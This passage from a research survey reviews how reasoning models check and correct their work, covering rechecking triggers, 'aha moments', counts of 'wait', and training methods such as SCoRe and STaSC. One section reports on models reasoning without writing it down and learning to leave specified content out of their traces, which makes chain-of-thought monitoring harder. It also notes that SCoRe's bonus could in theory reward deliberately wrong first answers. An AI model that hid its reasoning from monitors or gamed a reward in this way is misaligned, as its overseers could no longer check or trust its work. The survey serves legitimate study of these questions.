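The method's main limit is that it misses corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model calculating 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 4 is 58, then changes it to 68 before adding, the correction counts as forward reasoning. So does QwQ's backtracking in the 4×4 Sudoku, which came long before it had a finished grid. Search puzzles call for this kind of reconsideration. Kang and colleagues' results therefore show that models seldom change an answer they have stated, but a correct first answer may depend on earlier checks.

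In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces by three open models after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and its probability. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models kept hedging and rechecking after that point, but the answer stayed the same, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding.

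The answer was less settled before the boundary. In many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH500, the model, if stopped earlier, would have given an answer different from its final one with high confidence. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The candidate method could miss such changes because the model may not have written the earlier answer down.

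Such a change is not always a correction. A model stopped after adding 33 and 20 might answer 53 because it had not yet subtracted the multiples of 15. Scalena and colleagues also left out problems the models could solve without reasoning, so their sample favours traces in which the written work matters.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Models learn more from traces that contain many late checks, which is puzzling if those checks add so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They chose traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the traces at the first candidate answer for one set, the second for the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the number of problems covered fell from 6,754 in the set with the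 shortest traces to 3,405 in the set with the longest.

Models trained on the longest version of Qwen3-8B's traces scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the repeated checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

Most of the rechecking in these traces was of answers that were already right, so the traces contained few corrections to learn from. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of training traces in which a right candidate answer replaced a wrong one, from none to all. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the versions of each model, with no clear trend, and the models did not get better at correcting wrong candidates.

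Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it added 7.7 points to the accuracy of first answers and 0.1 points to the gain from later reflections. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it added 4.6 and 0.3 points. These experiments did not measure checking before the first answer, so better checking at that stage could still explain some of the improvement in first answers.

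### What sets off needless rechecking

A model sometimes keeps doubting an answer that is already correct, so an error in that answer cannot be the cause of the doubt. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this doubt to a quick guess the model makes when it reads the question. For example, DeepSeek-R1's quick guess for the number of r's in "strawberry" was 2. Its reasoning reached the correct answer, 3, and then continued to question it.

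To measure these guesses, Dang and colleagues had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions into halves by how far the guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning. Traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the greater mismatch. Within a task, the models took about the same time to reach a first answer regardless of the mismatch, so harder questions probably do not explain the extra text.

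Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 tested whether the guess causes the rechecking. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the trace contained an answer. This shortened the text after that point by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, including AIME 2025, where the model solved three more of the 30 problems. But deleting the question also removes what the model needs for a proper check, which could also explain the shorter text.

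The other intervention changed the guess. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements that gave true or false answers to particular letter-counting questions. False statements lengthened the reasoning from 356 to 455 tokens, and true ones shortened it from 601 to 412, compared with training on statements about other questions. This is good evidence that a conflicting guess can cause rechecking.

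Models make such checks spontaneously, but they do so when two answers disagree, regardless of which one is wrong. Comparing a result with a rough estimate is sensible when the estimate is reliable, but on AIME 2024 the models' most common immediate answers were right for at most one problem in 30.

### "Aha moments" and accuracy

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) looked for sudden insights that rescue a failing solution, an idea encouraged by the "aha moment" in R1-Zero's trace. It examined more than a million traces, most of them from small Qwen and Llama models at successive stages of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged that about 6.3% of the traces abandoned one approach for another partway through. On mathematics, traces with such a shift were less accurate than those without one in every model.

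| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| **GPT-4o** | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper also reports a combined accuracy of 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without one. That comparison is misleading because it includes sliding-block puzzles, on which the model changed course often and solved almost nothing. The figures for R1 are doubtful too, since the paper elsewhere reports that R1 shifted at a rate of no more than 0.25% on the same problems.

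Attempts in which a model changes course may be less accurate because models have more reason to change course on problems they find hard. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the accuracy deficit of these attempts fell from 18.4 points to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics. Even the remaining deficit may not be caused by changing course, since a model has more reason to try something else when an attempt is going badly. The prompts also invited reconsideration, so the shifts were not entirely spontaneous.

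In a separate test, the researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer again with a message that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By the paper's counts, the model fixed about 23% of its wrong answers and broke about 23% of its right ones. With the two rates about equal, accuracy rose only because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones.

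Rethinking was also associated with lower accuracy outside mathematics. Luo, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *RiskCueBench*, a benchmark of 1,648 videos, showed models the moments before a possible car crash, ship collision, arson attack or violent protest and asked whether danger was coming. Responses containing words such as "wait" or "actually" were 15 to 26 points less accurate than the others. Some of them left a mistaken perception in place, while others replaced a correct judgement with speculation. The researchers suggest that the videos contained too little evidence for further thought to help. A mathematics problem, by contrast, usually contains everything needed to check the answer.

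Luo, Prabhu and colleagues write that self-correction reduces accuracy, but they also acknowledge that these responses were longer and may have concerned harder videos. Their summary score for the effect has a separate flaw. It multiplies each group's F1 by that group's share of the responses before subtracting one from the other. Suppose F1 is 0.6 in both groups, and 30% of the responses contain signs of rethinking. The score is then

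0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.24

This looks like harm even though rethinking made no difference, so the reported scores of −0.21 to −0.45 cannot show that rethinking did harm. The direct comparison of accuracy does not have this flaw.

### What counting "wait" measures

Many studies count words such as "wait" because doing so is easy and needs no judge, but the same word can accompany different kinds of reasoning. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal features that make a model more or less likely to write "wait". Different features led to restarting the problem, recalling knowledge, expressing doubt or double-checking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by whether it comes before or after a jump in the model's confidence in its answer. Before the jump, the model is extending or reconsidering its reasoning,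 and after it, the model is rechecking an answer it has already found.

A single trace can contain both useful and wasteful checks, and counting words like "wait" doesn't distinguish them. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) analyses a trace in which a small Qwen model used "wait" 17 times. Two early uses came in useful stretches of reasoning, while a late one reopened a step the model had already confirmed and led to about 700 wasted tokens.

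*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training of open models. It included 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases, and phrases such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it. Most models that used "wait" had probably learned it from reasoning traces in their earlier training text. When the word becomes more frequent during reinforcement learning, the training may therefore only be amplifying an existing habit, and models can make large gains without it.

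The word can still carry information about errors. Kou and colleagues gave the open model OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the faulty cases and 25.4% of the correct ones. Before it, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. It had become better at signalling errors but also raised more false alarms. If one partial solution in 20 contained such an error, the share of "waits" that followed an error would be

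(0.05 × 0.737) / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) ≈ 13%

The other 87% would follow correct work.

A language model can judge whether a sentence revises earlier work without relying on particular words, but it can also be wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some written before reinforcement learning and some after. By the experts' labels, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language-model judge's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another judge's labels closely matched the experts'.

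### Whether a written check affects the answer

A model may write a check without using its result. To measure the influence of each step, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in it and recorded how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

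score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

On the MATH problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps, which include some self-checks, "decorative".

A low score is unsurprising for a check that confirms an answer the model has already reached, and the check might still have mattered if the answer had been wrong. In a more troubling example from the paper, the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in the trace, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

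*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that many written reconsiderations are genuine. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the classifiers could often identify the answer of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b long before the text revealed it. In one trace, R1 went through all four options three times while the classifier's confidence barely changed. On difficult science questions, the text and the classifiers' predictions moved toward an answer at more similar rates, especially for R1.

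Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking occurred in 4.5% of steps in traces where R1 seemed internally unsure, compared with 2.0% in traces where the classifier was confident throughout. This difference supports a link with real uncertainty, but not the abstract's claim that such moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

The timing was also inconsistent. On the easier questions, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the predicted answer, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come before one. This pattern changed with the size of shift and the number of steps the researchers chose to compare. In one clear case, a question about Python 3, R1's predicted answer was at first the one for Python 2, and it changed at about the point where the text took the version into account.

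A better test would compare different continuations from the same point of conflict. Guo and colleagues designed their rebus benchmark to allow this. They restart the model from that point and vary whether it keeps its earlier reasoning and whether it gets an independent search for candidate answers.

### Missing checks and hidden traces

A model may have checked its work even if its reasoning trace shows no check. Hidden self-correction after planted errors already suggested this, and newer models can do more work without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this ability with mathematics problems. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability could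 presumably also recheck a short calculation without writing it down.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can increase this kind of control. OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the paper, expect traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

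The reasoning a model writes down may also be hard to interpret. Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research reads traces from OpenAI models that ordinary users do not see. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports that he found words such as "craft" and "illusions" became much more common during training. He estimated that their meaning was unclear about two thirds of the time. In one trace, the model wrote "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a mathematics problem and then carried on with the calculation.

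Techno 之王 describes Schoen's access to internal traces as rare. Luo, Prabhu and colleagues could not read Gemini-Flash-3's internal traces, so they could not measure its self-correction. Most research on unprompted checking therefore relies on open models, whose traces anyone can read. The percentages from this research may not hold for the leading closed models, and outside researchers can test that only if the developers let them read the full traces.

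## Training experiments on unprompted correction

R1-Zero checks its work unprompted, but its developers scored its answers against an answer key throughout training. Outside feedback during training can therefore help create a checking habit that persists without feedback. Training experiments vary what a model learns from and then test it without help. They can show where unprompted checking comes from and whether it develops together with the ability to use feedback.

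### How the two main kinds of training work

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues text but has had little training in answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. This training raises the probability of the tokens in each solution, so the model learns to imitate the solution, including any "wait" in it.

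In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes its own solutions and a program compares the results with an answer key or runs tests on them. Training then makes the better solutions more likely. R1-Zero's developers used a method called GRPO, which scores each solution relative to a group of solutions to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

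R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question. If four of them received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right solution would have an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training makes a check more likely if it corrects a solution that would have been wrong, but also if it was useless in a solution that was right anyway.

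Unlike the feedback in Reflexion, the reward changes the model's weights and never appears in its context.

### How R1-Zero's reflection grew

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that reflective words became five to seven times as frequent during R1-Zero's training, and that the use of "wait" spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. The paper presents the spike as a distinct change in how the model reasons. But it also reports that responses became much longer at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. The higher limit may explain part of the spike.

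Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions. They counted a passage as reflection only if both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini flagged it. The base model already produced such passages, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning thus made an existing behavior more common. Its initial frequency is less clear because the count included any question for which at least one of eight responses contained reflection.

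R1-Zero's correct answers to these questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. The extra length alone could explain a five- to sevenfold rise in the number of reflective words, but not a rise in their share of the text.

The length may be partly a side effect of GRPO, which averages the update for each solution over its tokens, so long wrong solutions receive a weaker penalty per token. For example, an advantage of −0.58 comes to −0.00058 per token in a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens, but −0.000058 in one of 10,000. When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this bias in their own training runs, wrong responses stopped growing steadily longer. The bias's effect on R1-Zero is uncertain. R1-Zero's wrong answers were 1.65 times as long as its right ones, but the base model's ratio was already 1.67.

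They also took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. As in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's comparison, however, the model may have reflected more in attempts that were already going wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues add that reflection might still help a model explore during training.

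### Reflection during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, looks for reflection at an even earlier stage. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from the open OLMo-2 family. They gave each checkpoint a question and flawed reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,". In the tests of "situational reflection", the reasoning came from another source, usually a correct solution that a stronger model had altered. In the tests of "self-reflection", it was the tested model's own failed attempt.

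The study calls reflection explicit if the response acknowledges the mistake and implicit if the response reaches the right answer without doing so. It uses four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of responses with the right answer.
- The explicit reflection rate is the share that acknowledge a mistake, whether or not the new answer is right.
- Explicit reflection accuracy is the share that acknowledge a mistake and give the right answer.
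- Implicit reflection accuracy is the share that give the right answer without acknowledging a mistake.

The last of these is generous, because it includes cases that Jia and Mu would call bypass.

Across 240 combinations of six task sets and 40 checkpoints, the models corrected at least one error from another source in 231 and at least one of their own in 154. The gap is weak evidence that models find their own errors harder to correct. The altered version of GSM8K had 9,070 items, while the models' own failures on GSM8K numbered between 68 and 140, so at least one success was much more likely in the altered set. The self-reflection sets also contained only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed.

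On GSM8K errors from another source, accuracy and the explicit reflection rate both correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining compute. On the models' own errors, the correlation was 0.75 for the explicit reflection rate but only 0.26 for accuracy. With more pretraining, the models tended to point out their own mistakes more often, but their success in fixing them rose much less consistently. As in Tsui's benchmark, every item contained a mistake, so the test cannot measure false alarms.

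To find out what "Wait," contributed, the researchers also tried no trigger at all and the trigger "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a trigger, later checkpoints recovered more often, mostly without mentioning the error. The results with "Wait," fitted a simple formula:

accuracy = e × (accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (implicit accuracy without a trigger)

Here, e is the share of responses that acknowledge a mistake after "Wait,". If e were 0.4 and the two accuracies were 70% and 20%, the result would be 40%. Once a model acknowledged the mistake, it did about as well as if the text had stated that there was one.

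However, the experimenters supplied the "Wait," themselves. Pretraining had taught the OLMo-2 models to respond to this cue, but they rarely produced it on their own. Kou and colleagues found the word only 0.16 times per thousand tokens in the output of the 7-billion-parameter base model.

In the next generation, OLMo-3, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces after the main pretraining. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base versions did not use it.

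### Habits that reinforcement learning can build on

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, examined how much a model's initial habits matter. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

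The researchers looked for four habits in the models' output: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and it verified and backtracked more as its scores rose. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone could not show that these habits mattered.

Before repeating the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Llama to imitate Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed habits such as backtracking. When the examples included backtracking, Llama went on to improve about as much as Qwen. When they were the same length but filled with placeholder text, its accuracy stayed at 30% to 35%, so length alone was not enough. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

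This last result suggests that models learned the habits by imitation, and that reinforcement learning kept the ones that led to right answers. When the examples contained all four habits, verification and backtracking increased during reinforcement learning, while the other two declined.

Llama could also learn the habits from material other than Countdown. In another experiment, it was first trained on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages that contained these habits. It then did about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on pages with few such habits improved little.

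Countdown is an especially favourable test, because the arithmetic is easy to check and a solver often has to try many combinations. Kou and colleagues found large gains on broader mathematics in models that almost never wrote "wait". The two findings are compatible if those models used different words when checking their work, or checked it without saying so. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried combinations until one worked.

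Reinforcement learning does not always make reflective words more common. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), words such as "recheck" became more frequent when a small Qwen model trained on a single problem, but slightly less frequent when it trained on about 1,200 problems.

### Why imitating corrections falls short

The evidence is mixed on whether training on examples of successful correction is enough to teach a model to correct itself. Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 correction traces greatly reduced the blind spot for planted errors. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces cut at different points, the improvement was mainly in the models' first answers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on artificial examples made Llama 3.1 8B attempt more corrections without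 raising their success rate.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, studied why imitation falls short and developed an alternative, SCoRe. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved mathematics problems and, after every solution, received the same instruction, which said there might be an error and asked the model to correct it "if any". The researchers tried two sets of fine-tuning examples, one containing the model's own successful corrections and the other pairing its wrong solutions with right ones. The fix and break rates below are derived from the paper's figures.

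| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| **Imitating successful corrections** | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| **Imitating paired solutions** | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| **SCoRe** | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues identify two problems with imitation, the first of which is distribution shift. As fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting stored answers from before training but worse at correcting its own new ones, because its mistakes no longer matched those in the examples.

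An experiment with code also provides good evidence that a model can learn to correct another model's errors without learning to correct its own. After fine-tuning on paired programs, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. When it reviewed its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

The second problem is what the researchers call behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then leave it unchanged. When they added examples of right answers that stayed right to the paired set, the model's second answers neither corrected mistakes nor introduced new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by answering well the first time and repeating that answer.

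SCoRe uses two stages of reinforcement learning to prevent this:

1. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the base model. The model can then earn more only by making better revisions.
2. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second, equal to α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a positive constant.

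If α were 2, a second answer would receive a reward of 3 for correcting a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The total reward would be higher for a mistake followed by a correction than for two right answers, so the model could in theory increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong. That does not seem to have happened, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

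In mathematics, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones (14.4 points) rather than fixing more wrong answers (1.2 points). On the programming benchmark HumanEval, by contrast, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers. The share of all problems that the model fixed on review rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that it changed from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

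When Kumar and colleagues trained the model only on single attempts, its first answers improved to 61.8% accuracy, but reviewing them lowered accuracy to 59.4%. They also compared two ways to use a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while splitting the budget evenly between first attempts and corrections raised it by 10.5.

The researchers say they aim to teach models to fix mistakes "on-the-fly", but the model always receives an instruction before its second attempt, so the experiment measures prompted self-review.

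### Small models trained on their own corrections

In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) tried to make imitation work by renewing the training examples. In their method, STaSC, a model answers factual questions, writes corrections and is fine-tuned on those that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and then the process repeats. In some versions, the updated model also writes new first answers, so the examples reflect its current mistakes. The researchers use an answer key to select the examples, but the model has no access to it during testing.

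In the most successful version, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini's first answers rose from 29.4% to 39.2%, and its corrected answers reached 39.4%. Qwen2.5-1.5B's first answers rose from 21.2% to 24.4%, but its corrected answers reached only 23.2%. These are the best scores from any round, so they somewhat overstate performance. Nearly all of the improvement was in the first answers, even though the fine-tuning used only the text of the corrections.

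In another version, the original Phi-3-mini always wrote the first answers and the trained model corrected them, which raised accuracy from 29.4% to 37.4%. Correction may account for little of this gain. Training had also improved the model's ability to answer the questions, so it might have done about as well without seeing the first answers.

### Feedback in training and feedback at test time

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models written critiques during training but none at test time. Such critiques can explain what went wrong in an answer, while an answer key provides only a grade. Ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns taught the models to revise well after a critique but hardly improved the answers they gave before receiving one.

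Two proposed methods train models using critiques. In the first, the model writes an improved answer after a critique and then learns to give that answer when it sees only the question. In the second, it learns to predict the critique itself. Both beat standard methods on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. The first can improve answers without teaching reflection, since the model may just learn to avoid the mistake. Better first answers after training with feedback are therefore not evidence that the model checks its work unprompted.

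Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in the other direction, from solving problems alone to using feedback, in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. They trained two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, on mathematics. One practised giving single answers, while the other practised with a teacher model that could see the solution and gave hints without revealing it. Both then received a teacher's help on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistic problems.

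| Training | Average score with a teacher's help |
|---|---|
| **No additional training** | 31.9% |
| **Single answers** | 31.9% |
| **Practice with a teacher** | 38.9% |

Training the model to solve problems alone did not help it use feedback on these tasks, but training it with a teacher did. In one example, the original model received precise corrections but repeated its wrong answer and eventually stopped reasoning.

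Klissarov and colleagues also trained a model to predict the teacher's comments. At test time, it criticised its own answers without access to the solution and then revised them. It did better than a model that received help from a real teacher. Feedback-driven training can improve self-correction without feedback, at least when the model learns to produce criticism as well as follow it. But this too is prompted self-review, because the procedure calls for each critique. Dong and colleagues' results with agents also suggest that the two abilities overlap only partly.

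*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) separates the stages more strictly. A model trains on explanations of its past attempts but has none of them in its context when it tries again, so any benefit must come from the changed weights.

Several of these experiments could be described as "self-correction without feedback", so a test needs to specify the stage at which feedback was present and what started the check.

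| Experiment | Feedback in training | Feedback at test time | What starts the check at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reflexion** | No training in the experiment | Yes | The loop, after a failure |
| **SCoRe** | Answer key | None | An instruction |
| **R1-Zero** | Answer key | None | The model |
| **Gemini with a teacher** | Answer key and hints | Hints | The teacher's hint |
| **Gemini as its own teacher** | Answer key and hints | None | The procedure |

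SCoRe's gains do not contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that models lost accuracy when they reviewed their answers. Neither experiment gave the model feedback at test time, but SCoRe had trained its model specifically to review answers, using rewards based on an answer key. It also trained and tested the model on the same kind of mathematics problem. A model that has learned to review one kind of problem may not review others equally well, so researchers should also report which tasks the training feedback covered.
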